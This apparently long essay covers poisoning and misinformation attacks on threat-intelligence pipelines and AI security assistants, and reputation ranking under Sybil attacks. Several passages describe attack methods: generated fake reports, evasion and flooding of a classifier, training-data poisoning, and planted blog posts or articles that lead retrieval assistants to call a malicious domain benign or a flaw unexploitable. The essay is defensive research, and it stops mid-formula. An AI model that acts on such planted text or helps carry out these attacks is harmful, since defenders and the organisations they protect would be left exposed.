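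In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues tested whether professionals could recognise machine-written threat reports. They further trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 1,000 articles from KrebsOnSecurity, 16,000 CVE records and 500 technical reports on attacker groups. They then gave it the first sentence of a real text and had it generate the rest. One generated text described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, as Russian.

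Ten security professionals, with 15 years' experience on average, each judged 28 real and 28 generated texts.

| | Judged true | Judged fake |
|---|---|---|
| Real texts | 206 | 74 |
| Generated texts | 220 | 60 |

They were right 266 times out of 560, or 47.5 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. The paper also reports an accuracy of 36.8 per cent, which doesn't match its own counts. They believed about three quarters of both the real and the fake items.

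The judges were not allowed to use search engines, and a search would have corrected the claim about APT41 in seconds. The result shows that the writing didn't reveal the fakes, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a working analyst would act on one. *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) later also found that people couldn't recognise generated threat intelligence, whatever their background, according to a summary in *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025).

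Ranade and colleagues also fed a fake text into a pipeline that builds a knowledge graph. The text concerned the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in a software company's updates. It garbled a real news story, claiming that the attack involved a user clicking an icon to connect to a service page. The pipeline recorded "clicks an icon" as a technique of the SolarWinds attackers. A query for campaigns that had used that technique then returned SolarWinds, and a query for the campaign's techniques returned true and false ones in the same list.

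This error would hardly help an attacker. But an attacker could edit such a text to include a chosen address or program name, and Ranade and colleagues warn that a system might then treat the attacker's tools as harmless.

### Fooling the relevance classifier

Shafee and colleagues tried three attacks, mostly on a classifier built to find security news on Twitter. They started with 31,281 tweets from 2016 to 2018, 11,074 of them about security.

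For the evasion attack, ChatGPT-4o rewrote each security tweet so that it kept its three most telling words but was no longer about security. A warning about a flaw in the networking library Apache MINA could become a notice about a "Remote Configuration Expansion (RCE) Module". In security, RCE means remote code execution, the ability to run one's own code on someone else's machine. Three reviewers threw out 1,340 texts that didn't look like security news, which left 9,734.

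The specialised classifier accepted 97 per cent of the fake texts as security news. ChatGPT-4o, which had written them, accepted 75 per cent, and GPT-5-mini accepted 68 per cent. When the researchers repeated the test with passages from threat reports of 2020 to 2024, the rates were 97, 81 and 74 per cent. Models have improved a good deal since then, and a current one might recognise more of the texts as fake.

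These false positive rates apply only to texts that the researchers designed to cause false positives. They revised their instructions to ChatGPT-4o five times, and the first version fooled the classifier only 51 per cent of the time. The 97 per cent also leaves out the texts that the reviewers rejected. If those count as failures, the attack succeeded with 85 per cent of the generated texts. Neither figure measures how often the classifier is wrong about ordinary tweets.

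The rates are an even weaker guide to the damage a whole pipeline would suffer. The rewritten tweets contained no false intelligence, only irrelevant text that looked like intelligence, so they would mainly waste analysts' time. A relevance classifier judges a text's topic, not its truth, so even a perfect one would let through an invented report of a data breach. Someone who wants to plant a false report therefore doesn't need to evade the classifier. Whether the report then does harm depends on the later stages, and the experiments didn't follow any text through extraction to an alert.

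In the *flooding* attack, a model wrote ten paraphrases of every real security tweet, for a total of 110,740. The classifier accepted 88 per cent of them, or about nine for each original. At a hundred tokens each and ten dollars per million tokens, the paraphrases would cost about $110 to write. The classifier was right to accept them, because they were about security. The danger is that someone will count nine versions of one tweet as nine reports, as with feeds that copy one another. The study didn't measure how analysts coped with the paraphrases.

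### Poisoning the training data

The third attack was *poisoning* in the narrow sense of corrupting a model's training data. An older study of spam filters explains the mechanism best.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a word-counting filter that users retrain on their own mail. Apart from a correction for rare words, its score for a word is

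*share of spam containing the word* / (*share of spam containing it* + *share of wanted mail containing it*).

Suppose a user has 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 wanted ones, and "meeting" appears in 10 of the spam messages and 100 of the wanted ones. The shares are 0.2 and 2 per cent, so the word scores 0.09, a strong sign of wanted mail. An attacker then sends 101 messages that each contain tens of thousands of common words, and the user correctly marks them as spam. "Meeting" now appears in 111 of 5,101 spam messages, so its score rises to 0.52 and the word no longer helps the filter. The same happens to most of the other words in the user's wanted mail.

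In the experiment, attack messages that made up 1 per cent of the training mail caused the filter to misclassify 36 per cent of wanted mail. The 1 per cent figure somewhat understates the size of the attack, because the messages were very long. When they made up 2 per cent of the messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the other mail combined, so a limit on length would have caught them.

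A *focused* attack is harder to notice. The attacker wants the filter to block one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and sends spam containing words that the bid will probably use. Adding 300 such messages to 5,000 ordinary ones changed the filter's verdict on 60 per cent of the target emails when the attacker guessed 30 per cent of their words. The exact figure is uncertain because the experiment used only 20 targets.

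An attacker could mislead a model that learns from threat reports by publishing accurate descriptions of real malware and filling them with the names of a company's ordinary files and servers. An honest reviewer would label each report as describing an attack, and the model might begin to treat the company's normal activity as a sign of an attack.

Shafee and colleagues used a cruder method. They took the 9,402 rewritten tweets that had fooled both the classifier and the reviewers, labelled them as security news, and added them to the classifier's training data in seven rounds.

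| Planted texts so far | Share of real security tweets still recognised |
|---|---|
| 500 | 93% |
| 1,500 | 92% |
| 4,500 | 90% |
| 6,000 | 85% |
| 7,242 | 77% |
| 8,734 | 65% |
| 9,402 | 49% |

The classifier's performance dropped only slightly until planted texts made up more than a quarter of its examples of security news, then fell quickly. Few attackers could reach that share against a team that checks its training data. The experiment also assumed that analysts would approve all these texts in their daily work, but the reviewers had only judged whether the texts resembled security news. Analysts who have to decide whether a threat is real would probably reject more of them.

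### Assistants that look things up

A planted document can mislead an assistant as soon as the assistant retrieves it, with no retraining. Jia and colleagues imagined an attacker who is about to use a new domain for malware. Before the attack, he publishes a blog post, supposedly by a security company, which says the domain belongs to a harmless browser extension and advises readers to suppress alerts about it. The researchers added the post to about 300 excerpts from security reports and news, then asked the assistant about the domain. It answered that the domain was benign. One post was enough because the domain hadn't been used yet and nobody else had written about it.

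Filters that look for hidden instructions don't catch false facts in planted reports, because a false fact isn't an instruction. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) makes the same point about security tools that return plausible but wrong data.

*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of planted reports against AI agents. The researchers gave agents access to 8,651 articles on exploiting vulnerabilities and planted false ones, each of which took 30 to 60 minutes to write. The agents had to break into practice targets or work out how to exploit real, published vulnerabilities. A typical planted article named the right kind of flaw, then argued in the first person, with invented measurements, that it could not be exploited.

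Whether an agent believed a false claim depended mainly on what it could check the claim against.

| What could refute the claim | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Source code or settings in front of the agent | Rejected it |
| The model's own knowledge | Newer models rejected some claims that older ones had believed |
| Only a test of the running software, or details of its exact version | Believed it |

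Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about three famous flaws, including Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging library. It accepted seven of the eight false claims about flaws published after its training data ended. These were mostly claims that a built-in protection blocked the attack. The exception concerned the Redis database, about which the model had enough information to detect the error. In the practice challenges, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro accepted all nine claims tested on them.

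Those results describe a bad case in which the planted article had no competition, because the researchers either gave it directly to the agent or removed the correct articles from the collection where necessary. They also sorted the real vulnerabilities into the three groups partly by how the model had behaved, so the groups don't independently predict the results. Still, a new vulnerability often has only one or two articles about it in its first days, and a defender's assistant that believed a false one might report that fixing a dangerous flaw can wait.

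Newer models will be trained on more information, but their training data can't cover a flaw published last week. An agent could do better by inspecting the installed version and testing it, but none of the agents in the study tried this.

An AI assistant's instructions can make planted reports more or less harmful. *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) describes a system that turns security companies' reports into a knowledge graph and then into plans for finding intruders. With a generic prompt, its plans for one case scored between 6 and 24 out of 100. Adding five rules, including one that required the plans to stay faithful to the source, raised the scores to about 80. That rule helps when the reports are true, but an assistant that follows it will also repeat the claims in a planted report.

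### What has happened outside the laboratory

All the attacks described so far in this section were experiments. Ranade and colleagues kept their fakes on their own machines, and Park and colleagues planted theirs in a private copy of the collection.

Several real cases come close to this kind of attack. The invented SQLite records reached a government advisory, although nobody has established why they were published. In January 2024, the car rental company Europcar denied a claimed breach of 50 million users and said the data on offer were fake. In January 2021, Google reported that government-backed attackers had set up fake accounts and blogs about exploits to target security researchers, so attackers do write plausible security articles, though those were aimed at people.

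The case that most resembles poisoning involved files, not reports. Somebody altered a ransomware sample and uploaded the variants to VirusTotal, the file-checking service. Several detection systems that use VirusTotal's data then classified the variants as that ransomware. Ranade and colleagues cite the case from MITRE's collection, where it is based on work by researchers at the security company McAfee. None of these cases shows that a planted article has corrupted a company's detection model or assistant. Such damage would be hard to notice, and a company that noticed it would have little reason to announce it.

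### Defences, from collection to retraining

The simplest defence is to collect only from a fixed list of sources and keep a dated copy of every item. The copies stop anyone from changing the training data by editing an old article. If a source turns out to be bad, the team can remove everything that came from it and retrain.

Restricting an assistant to a fixed list of trusted sources delays warnings. Shafee and colleagues cite research that found security-related tweets as early as 148 days before the NVD disclosed the vulnerability. Trusted sources can also be hacked or go out of date, so someone has to maintain the list. Park and colleagues say restricting sources is often the strongest practical defence, but that it does little harm for well-known flaws like Log4Shell and a great deal for new ones, where the assistant most needs fresh articles.

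Teams can reduce this problem by holding back new sources for different lengths of time. A detection model that trains on three-month-old reports is somewhat less current, but by then other researchers have often confirmed or contradicted them. An assistant can't wait three months for news of a flaw that attackers are using today. It can retrieve the article at once if it labels the source as new and doesn't rely on it alone. Holding sources back won't stop a patient attacker, who can publish harmless articles for a year before the false one.

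Jia and colleagues tried something in between by giving each document a credibility score based on how well other documents supported it. With the scores, the assistant stopped calling the attacker's domain benign and answered that it didn't know. In five questions about known attacker groups, each with ten planted passages, it answered four correctly and declined the fifth, for which it had retrieved only planted text. Five questions are too few for a reliable rate. The method also lowers the score of a genuine first report by an unknown researcher, and the study didn't measure how often this happens.

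Checking claims against independent observation tests more directly whether they are true. Park and colleagues told their agent to separate the claims it could verify from those it couldn't. It then accepted almost none of the planted claims on five challenges where it had previously accepted all of them. The agent could check claims against the program's source code. Without such evidence, the instruction makes it more cautious but doesn't give it the right answer. Retrieving several articles also helped, but only when one of them was correct.

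An assistant's checks should help establish whether a domain is malicious. The fake blog post said that none of VirusTotal's engines had flagged the domain. That would probably be true of any domain the attacker hadn't used yet, so an assistant that looked it up there would find the post confirmed. It would be better to check where the domain points, who registered it and when, and whether any of the company's machines have contacted it. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) proposes fixed checks on feeds before they reach an AI agent. These can stop malformed data, but well-formed false reports will pass. A company should therefore not let an assistant suppress an alert or postpone a fix based on retrieved text alone.

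A team can directly measure how much a suspect message would harm a detection model if added to its training data. Nelson and colleagues did this for a spam filter with a method they called Reject On Negative Impact. They trained the filter on 20 messages, with and without the suspect message, and compared its results on 50 test messages, repeating this five times with different samples. On average, adding a dictionary attack message reduced the number of wanted messages classified correctly by at least 6.8, while adding ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between the two caught every dictionary attack message and no ordinary spam.

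The test was small, and the method failed against focused attacks because a message aimed at one future email does no visible harm to the filtering of others. Nelson and colleagues called an effective defence against such attacks an open problem. A team can partly address this weakness by including the most likely targets in the test set, such as its own update servers and its main suppliers' software.

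Retraining a large model for every item would cost too much, so a team would have to test items in batches, preferably one per source. It should also compare each new version with an old, trusted one. If the team in Shafee and colleagues' experiment had accepted any retraining that lost no more than two percentage points from one version to the next, it would have let through 4,500 planted texts, because the classifier fell from 93 to 92 and then to 90 per cent. Comparing it with the first version would have shown a three-point loss and stopped the third round.

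A trusted test set becomes outdated as attackers change their methods, and a model that has correctly learned something new may do worse on old examples. Someone has to add new, verified cases and keep them out of the training data.

Models should not learn automatically from outcomes that nobody has reviewed. If a system treats every alert that analysts don't challenge as confirmed, a flood that overwhelms them also becomes training data. An assistant that saves its own answers and retrieves them later has the same problem, because a planted claim it has repeated then seems to have a second source. Elastic avoids this by keeping past verdicts out of its triage agent's rules.

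Reviewing a report helps only if the reviewer checks whether it is true. Shafee and colleagues' reviewers, who asked only whether a text looked like security news, approved 88 per cent of the fakes. Checking for truth takes longer. At five minutes per item, checking 1,000 new training examples would take 83 hours, and checking 200 would take about 17. A team with 17 hours a month to spare should train on 200 checked examples, drawn from many sources, even in a month when 100,000 new texts arrive.

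## Ranking sources when accounts are cheap to create

If a team can check only 200 of 100,000 texts, an obvious way to choose them is to rank the people and organisations that sent them. An engineer with a full queue can rank reporters in the same way, and a company with too many feeds can rank suppliers. But attackers can manipulate the ranking. Someone who wants people to believe a false report can open accounts, give them a history and use them to vouch for one another. Web search engines faced this problem more than twenty years ago, when people began to manufacture the links that determined which pages ranked highest.

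### Link farms

PageRank, which Google's founders and their colleagues described in 1998, scores a web page by the links that point to it. A link from a high-scoring page counts for more, and a page with many links divides its vote among them. In the notation of Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, the score of page *p* is

*r*(*p*) = *α* × Σ *r*(*q*)/*ω*(*q*) + (1 − *α*)/*N*.

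The sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, *ω*(*q*) is the number of links on *q*, and *N* is the number of pages on the web. The constant *α*, usually 0.85, sets how much of the score comes from links. The last term is the same for every page.

That last term makes link farms effective, because every page gets a small score even if nobody links to it, and it can pass most of that score on. If someone creates 1,000 pages that nobody else links to, each with a single link to his shop, each page scores 0.15/*N* and passes on 85 per cent of that, so the shop receives 127.5/*N*. The average page scores about 1/*N*, so the shop scores about 128 times the average. If the shop also links back to the 1,000 pages, the score circulates between them and the shop reaches about 460 times the average, although no outsider has linked to it.

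Search companies employed people to find such farms by hand, which was slow and expensive. Some farms were easy to recognise because they had thousands of near-identical site names that all led to one machine. But as Gyöngyi and colleagues admit, sites that link to one another repeatedly may just have a lot in common.

### Spreading trust from checked pages

TrustRank changes the last term of the formula. It gives a starting score only to a small set of "seed" pages that a person has examined, rather than to every page equally. Trust then spreads from the seeds along their links, as in PageRank. A spammer can still create a million pages, but they start at zero, so linking them to one another creates no trust.

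TrustRank relies on good pages seldom linking to bad ones, but spammers post links on the unmoderated message boards of respectable sites. They also build "honey pots", pages that attract links by offering something useful, such as copies of technical manuals, but contain hidden links to spam. TrustRank limits the damage by reducing trust with each step away from the trusted seed pages. It also splits a page's trust among its links, since someone who adds hundreds of links probably takes less care over each one.

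The researchers tested the method on the AltaVista search engine's index from August 2003, which they grouped into 31 million sites. To find seeds, they ranked sites by how much of the web a reader could reach from them. The top of this list was full of spam, because spammers had copied an entire web directory. They took the top 25,000 sites, kept the 7,900 or so that appeared in a major directory, examined 1,250 of those by hand and accepted 178. They accepted only sites run by an identifiable body, such as a government office, a university or a company, because these were less likely to go bad later.

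To test TrustRank, Gyöngyi and his colleagues divided all sites into 20 groups by PageRank, each holding 5 per cent of the total score, and sampled 50 sites from each. Of the 1,000 sampled sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. Under PageRank, almost 20 per cent of the second-highest group was spam, and the share reached 50 per cent in the ninth and tenth. Under TrustRank, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell seven groups on average, while most good sites stayed about where they were. Gyöngyi judged the sites himself because the team couldn't find an independent expert with the time, so the results may contain some bias.

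TrustRank was much less useful at the bottom of the ranking. More than 13 million sites, over a third of the total, had no incoming links, so good and bad sites alike scored zero. This hardly matters to a search engine. For most queries people look only at the first screen of results, as *Topical TrustRank* points out, and an unlinked site would not have been on it. It matters much more to a programme that receives vulnerability reports, because someone unknown may report the year's most serious flaw.

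Vulnerability databases would also break the method's main assumption. People choose most of the links on good web pages, but software makes many of the links between vulnerability records. The fabricated SQLite advisories spread this way from MITRE to Red Hat and then to the Dutch government's cyber security centre. The researchers accepted institutions like these three as seeds, so TrustRank would have passed trust along those links to the account that posted the advisories. Anyone who ranks sources this way should count a link only if somebody checked the claim before linking to it.

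### The same calculation for people and feeds

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) applies a similar calculation to the members of a file-sharing network, where some people uploaded fake or infected files. It rates members instead of files because a malicious member could produce a virtually unlimited number of bad files. A malicious source can now produce false reports and indicators in the same way.

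Each member *i* keeps a count *s* for every other member *j*, the number of good files received from *j* minus the number of bad ones. The system replaces negative counts with zero and divides each remaining count by the member's total:

*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σⱼ max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0).

Every member therefore has one vote to divide among the others, and nobody gains influence by claiming a million good downloads. The trust scores are the solution of

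*t* = (1 − *a*)*C*ᵀ*t* + *ap*.

- *t* is the list of trust scores, one per member, which add up to 1.
- *C* is the table of the values *c*ᵢⱼ, with one row for each member who gives a rating.
- *C*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so that *C*ᵀ*t* adds up what each member receives, weighted by how much the system trusts the people who gave it.
- *p* is the list of restart weights, the trust that members receive without anyone's endorsement. These also add up to 1.
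- *a* is the share of all trust that returns to *p* at each step.

A member's trust is the share of time a visitor would spend there while moving through the network at random. At each step, the visitor either jumps to a member drawn from *p*, with probability *a*, or chooses the next member according to the current member's ratings. A computer finds these shares by starting from *p* and applying the formula repeatedly, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 members.

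The choice of *p* decides whether fake accounts pay. Suppose 100 honest members rate only one another, and an attacker adds 900 fake accounts that also rate only one another. Let *F* be the total trust of the fakes. If *p* is uniform, the fakes receive 90 per cent of all restarts, so

*F* = (1 − *a*)*F* + 0.9*a*, which gives *F* = 0.9.

The fakes hold 90 per cent of all trust without any honest endorsements, whatever the value of *a*. 9,900 fakes would hold 99 per cent.

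Now suppose *p* gives weight only to honest members whom somebody has vetted. The fakes get no restarts, and trust can reach them only through honest members who rate them well by mistake. If *f* is the share of honest members' ratings that goes to fakes, then

*F* = (1 − *a*)(*F* + *f*(1 − *F*)), which gives *F* = (1 − *a*)*f* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

With *a* = 0.15 and *f* = 0.01, the fakes hold 5.4 per cent. For small *f*, the simpler expression (1 − *a*)*f*/*a* is close enough and gives 5.7 per cent. The formula does not include the number of fake accounts, so adding a thousand more does not increase their share.

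Fake accounts that receive 1 per cent of honest ratings end up with more than 5 per cent of the trust because they rate only one another. The trust circulates among them until a restart removes it, which takes almost seven steps on average when *a* is 0.15. The table shows the effect of a larger *a*.

| | *a* = 0.15 | *a* = 0.30 | *a* = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes' share of trust if *f* = 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
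| Fakes' share if *f* = 1% | 5.4% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Fakes' share if *f* = 5% | 22% | 10% | 4.8% |
| Trust that gets four endorsements away from a seed | 52% | 24% | 6% |

Raising *a* keeps trust away from the fakes, but also from honest members whom the seeds don't know directly. The table also shows that language models can badly harm a seeded ranking if they make the fakes' work good enough to raise *f* from 1 to 5 per cent, whereas the number of fake accounts they run doesn't affect it.

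Kamvar and colleagues simulated a small network in which 40 per cent of the members were malicious, always uploaded bad files and endorsed one another. Without trust scores, about 87 per cent of downloads were bad. With them, the share fell to around 10 per cent, and many of those bad downloads came from honest members who had passed on bad files by accident. Three vetted members were enough to achieve this. With no vetted members, the attackers' endorsements of one another greatly raised their scores.

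### What no scoring formula can do

In a *Sybil attack*, someone creates many fake identities to gain influence in a system that counts identities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that a system can't rule out such attacks without a central authority to confirm that each identity belongs to someone different, except under assumptions that no large system meets.

Douceur's "The Sybil Attack" starts with the only test that strangers can set one another directly, a task that the weakest honest member's machine can finish only once in the time allowed. Someone with 1,000 times that computing power can finish it 1,000 times and pass as 1,000 people. If members take the test at different times, even a weak machine can pass it repeatedly under new names.

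Vouching doesn't solve the problem. If a group admits anyone whom three existing members vouch for, an attacker with three accounts can admit as many more as he likes. He may not even need three accounts to start. Suppose 300 honest organisations each test applicants on their own schedule. The attacker can divide them into 100 groups of three and pass one group's tests at a time, using a new name for each group. He ends up with 100 identities, each vouched for by three honest organisations.

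Many systems rely on an outside authority without having chosen one. A site that allows one account per internet address depends on whoever assigns the addresses, and Douceur warns that an unrelated change by that authority can remove the protection. Kamvar and colleagues proposed making new accounts harder to create by requiring a puzzle that only people could solve, such as reading distorted text, but computers have since learned to read such text.

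Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that an attacker with fake accounts can manipulate any *symmetric* scoring rule, meaning one that scores members only by who endorses whom, regardless of their names. Ordinary PageRank is symmetric. The result holds even if the attacker may add only one extra account, according to Loiseau's lecture slides *Network Economics* (2016). A safe rule has to treat some members as special from the start, as seeded rules do.

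Seeds are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a member of the 100-strong network receives 1 per cent of the others' ratings, about an average share, and rates other members honestly. With *a* = 0.15, his trust is about 0.8 per cent. If he then opens a second account and the two accounts rate only each other, the first rises to 2.9 per cent, nearly three times the average, and the second holds another 2.5 per cent. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes this attack on a version of PageRank that starts from a chosen member. Ignoring pairs who rate only each other would not help much, because a ring of three accounts still gives the first one about 2.1 per cent.

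PathRank, which ranks members by the shortest chain of endorsements from a fixed starting member, resists manipulation through fake accounts. Every chain to an attacker's fake accounts passes through the attacker, so they can't shorten the chain that leads to him. Another rule, max-flow, gives each endorsement a limited capacity and scores members by how much trust could flow to them from the starting member. Fake accounts can't add capacity to the paths that lead to the attacker, so they can't raise his score.

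Stannat and colleagues write that max-flow also protects the order of the ranking, but Loiseau writes that it doesn't. A small example supports Loiseau. Suppose the starting member endorses Ann with weight 3 and Bob with weight 2, and Ann endorses Bob with weight 2. Bob scores 4 and Ann 3. If Ann withdraws her endorsement, Bob's score falls to 2 and Ann ranks above him, though her own score is still 3.

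PathRank and max-flow also let an attacker add any number of fake accounts that score nearly as well as his own, because each account he endorses sits only one step further from the start than he does. Stannat and colleagues therefore add up the scores of all an attacker's accounts, and max-flow fails by that standard. A seeded EigenTrust caps the total but, unlike PathRank and max-flow, lets the attacker move it into one account.

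The protection a scoring system needs depends on how the score is used. A platform that allows every account above a certain score to send six reports a week must also cap the total across accounts, or an attacker will open a hundred of them. A team that reads reports in order of score must keep attackers from manipulating that order.

A platform at least has an operator who can choose the seeds. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a trade-off between three goals for reputation systems in decentralised networks: working in many settings, needing no trusted party and resisting Sybil attacks. HackerOne's customers and ISAC members already trust an operator, so they don't face the full trade-off.

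### What newcomers pay

An attacker with a bad score can drop the account and open another, which Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, call whitewashing. The usual defence is to trust new accounts no more than bad ones. EigenTrust does this by counting a member who has sent mostly bad files as zero, the same as a stranger. This removes the reason to switch accounts, but it also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

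Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how large this cost has to be. In their model, members meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see each name's history.

If nobody can change names, members can punish a cheat at the next meeting, and everyone does best by cooperating. If names are free, a cheat can take a new one each round and gain 2 every time. Members can stop this by making newcomers "pay their dues": established members cheat newcomers, who accept this. Someone who cheats and returns under a new name then gains 2 and loses 1, for a total of 1 over two rounds, while an honest member gains 2. But an honest newcomer also loses 1 on arrival.

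Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement can do much better than distrusting all newcomers once a few members are malicious or people sometimes make mistakes. They considered a gentler rule, which distrusts newcomers only after an established member has misbehaved. It works perfectly when nobody makes mistakes, but during a flood somebody misbehaves in every round, so newcomers would always be distrusted.

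Bounty platforms impose dues of this kind on newcomers. HackerOne gives unproven researchers three trial reports and then a 90-day wait. GitHub pays uninvited researchers about a quarter of what it pays invited ones for the same medium-severity flaw. The proof implies that some such burden is unavoidable while accounts are easy to create, but a programme can choose its form. A fee or a waiting period burdens honest and dishonest newcomers equally. Requiring a working demonstration adds very little work for honest newcomers, because a person who has found a real flaw has usually made one already.

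To make names harder to replace, Friedman and Resnick also proposed that a certificate provider give each person exactly one pseudonym for each "arena", such as a group of related forums, and use standard encryption to keep the pseudonym separate from the person's real name. For a researcher who fears an employer or a government, these certificates would be a better fit than HackerOne's identity check. Somebody would still have to check each person once, as Douceur's result requires, and a person banned on one platform could start afresh on another unless both platforms agreed to count as a single arena.

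### Scores on bounty platforms

HackerOne keeps two scores for each researcher. *Reputation* is a running total of points: 7 for a report the programme resolves, 0 for one it closes as informative, minus 5 for "not applicable" and minus 10 for spam. *Signal* is the average number of points per report over the past year, so it can't exceed 7. A researcher can build a high Reputation by sending many reports, but has to be usually right to have a high Signal.

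An account with only resolved and "not applicable" reports keeps a Signal of at least zero, the usual minimum, if at least five in every twelve are resolved. When reports can also be closed as informative, the outcome depends heavily on how programmes label their closures. A researcher whose record matched curl's queue in 2026 would have 15 per cent confirmed vulnerabilities, 43 per cent ordinary bugs and 42 per cent neither. If programmes close the last group as "not applicable", the researcher's Signal is −1.05 and most programmes with a minimum will reject the researcher. If they close it as informative, the same reports give a Signal of +1.05, enough to pass the minimum of 1.0 that Node.js set.

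Unlike EigenTrust, these scores don't weigh a verdict by who gave it. That is reasonable as long as only real companies can run programmes. If anyone could open one, an attacker could raise his score by reporting invented flaws to his own programme and resolving them, much as link farms raise a page's rank.

The scores did little to help curl because most of its reports come from strangers, and the scores are least informative about them. A stricter minimum score would also have kept out honest strangers.

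A good score also reflects only an account's past behaviour. Someone with ten resolved reports has 70 points, and can send 14 worthless ones before the average drops below zero. Kamvar and colleagues simulated this behaviour in their file-sharing network. Attackers who mixed good and bad files did the most damage when half their uploads were good, making 28 per cent of all downloads bad. They needed fewer good uploads when they divided the work, with some accounts uploading only good files and using the trust they earned to endorse others that uploaded only bad ones. This produced 5,000 bad downloads with 400 good uploads, while the mixed strategy needed more than 1,000. The endorsing accounts were hard to detect from their uploads because all their files were good.

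AI tools have made it easier to build a good track record, because a reporter can use a scanner to find real minor flaws and accumulate resolved reports. Zheng and colleagues found that reporters with a higher reputation tend to get better verdicts on similar reports, so a good record is also valuable.

Bulk submitters need many bad reports to succeed, so they use up a good score quickly, but someone planting false material may need only one. Kamvar and colleagues concede that EigenTrust can't handle a member who sends one infected file in every hundred. The best-known case is the attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. An account under the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years and became a maintainer, while accounts with little other history pressed the original maintainer to hand over more control. In early 2024 the new maintainer released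 versions with a back door. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it because logins to his machines had become about half a second slower.

A programme can limit this risk by restricting the privileges a good record earns. It can reasonably move an established researcher's report to the front of the queue, but it should still reproduce the flaw and have a second person review the patch, because neither check depends on the researcher's record.

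### Keeping a place for strangers

Strict ranking by source can shut out newcomers. If the engineer in the earlier example, who clears 40 of 53 reports a week, read them in order of the sender's score, the lowest 13 would go unread every week. Most of those would be from newcomers, who could never improve their scores because nobody reads their reports.

EigenTrust avoids this by sending 10 per cent of downloads to randomly chosen members with no trust. Kamvar and colleagues point out that a Sybil attack defeats this measure. An attacker fills the pool with thousands of new accounts, which receive nearly all of those downloads, and discards each account after a single bad upload. Honest newcomers are so outnumbered that almost nobody picks them.

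The same would happen in a bounty queue. If the engineer reserves four of the 40 weekly checks for newcomers, and four honest newcomers each submit a report alongside 200 machine-written ones, each honest report has a 2 per cent chance of being read that week. On average, the engineer would read one honest newcomer's report every three months.

Choosing by evidence works much better. At Elastic's typical price of about $2 a report, automated triage of all 204 would cost roughly $400. The engineer could then use the four checks on reports whose flaws were reproduced on the programme's own test machine. These would usually include an honest newcomer's report if it came with a working demonstration, and the attacker would have to supply real flaws to compete. The method fails for flaws that a test machine can't reproduce, so a few random picks are still worth making.

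### Scoring the people who supply indicators

MISP already lets each receiver set a confidence for each source, which feeds into an indicator's score. Most proposals calculate that confidence from the source's results instead. An ISAC could run EigenTrust on its members' feedback, setting *s*ᵢⱼ to the number of member *j*'s indicators that member *i* has confirmed minus the number it found to be false. It would initially trust a few members who record attacks with their own sensors and whose work the ISAC's staff have checked.

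The formula needs one change before it suits a flood. Suppose a bank has checked entries from three contributors.

| Contributor | Confirmed | False | Confirmed − false | Confirmed − 10 × false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful large supplier | 40 | 2 | 38 | 20 |
| A careful small supplier | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| A bulk supplier using a model | 600 | 400 | 200 | −3,400 |

Subtracting each supplier's false entries from its correct ones gives the bulk supplier 80 per cent of the bank's vote, although two in five of its entries are wrong. Weighting good and bad results equally makes sense in a file-sharing network, where a bad download wastes a few minutes, but a false threat indicator can cut off a hospital's vendor. If the bank counts each false entry as heavily as ten correct ones, the bulk supplier's share drops to zero and the two careful suppliers share the vote.

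The zero also makes the bulk supplier look exactly like a contributor the bank has never dealt with. An ISAC that wants to give strangers a trial should therefore keep a separate list of sources that have failed one.

A shortage of feedback is a bigger obstacle to ranking sources than the choice of formula. EigenTrust counts a member who has rated nobody as trusting the seeds, which the operator chooses. Few MISP members report sightings or false positives, so nearly all would be counted this way, and the ranking would mostly repeat the operator's original choice.

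Members may also hold back criticism. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative ratings, apparently because they feared getting one in return. A bank that depends on another bank's warnings has the same reason to stay quiet, so an ISAC should collect criticism privately.

Paying members for feedback could make the feedback worse. If an ISAC rewards members whose verdicts agree, members do best by giving the verdict they expect from the majority, as Loiseau's slides explain. A method called peer prediction pays raters for how well their verdict predicts another rater's. Honest rating is a stable outcome under this method, but so is everyone giving the same answer every time, which a group of fake accounts can easily arrange.

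A better approach is to score contributors against facts, where the ISAC can establish them. Let *x* be the confidence that a sender attaches to a STIX indicator, written as a fraction. The Brier rule, which Loiseau's slides introduce for weather forecasters, would give the sender 1 − (1 − *x*)² points if the indicator proves hostile and 1 − *x*² if it proves harmless. If a share *q* of a contributor's indicators is really hostile, the average score is

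1 − *q* + *q*² − (*x* − *q*)²,

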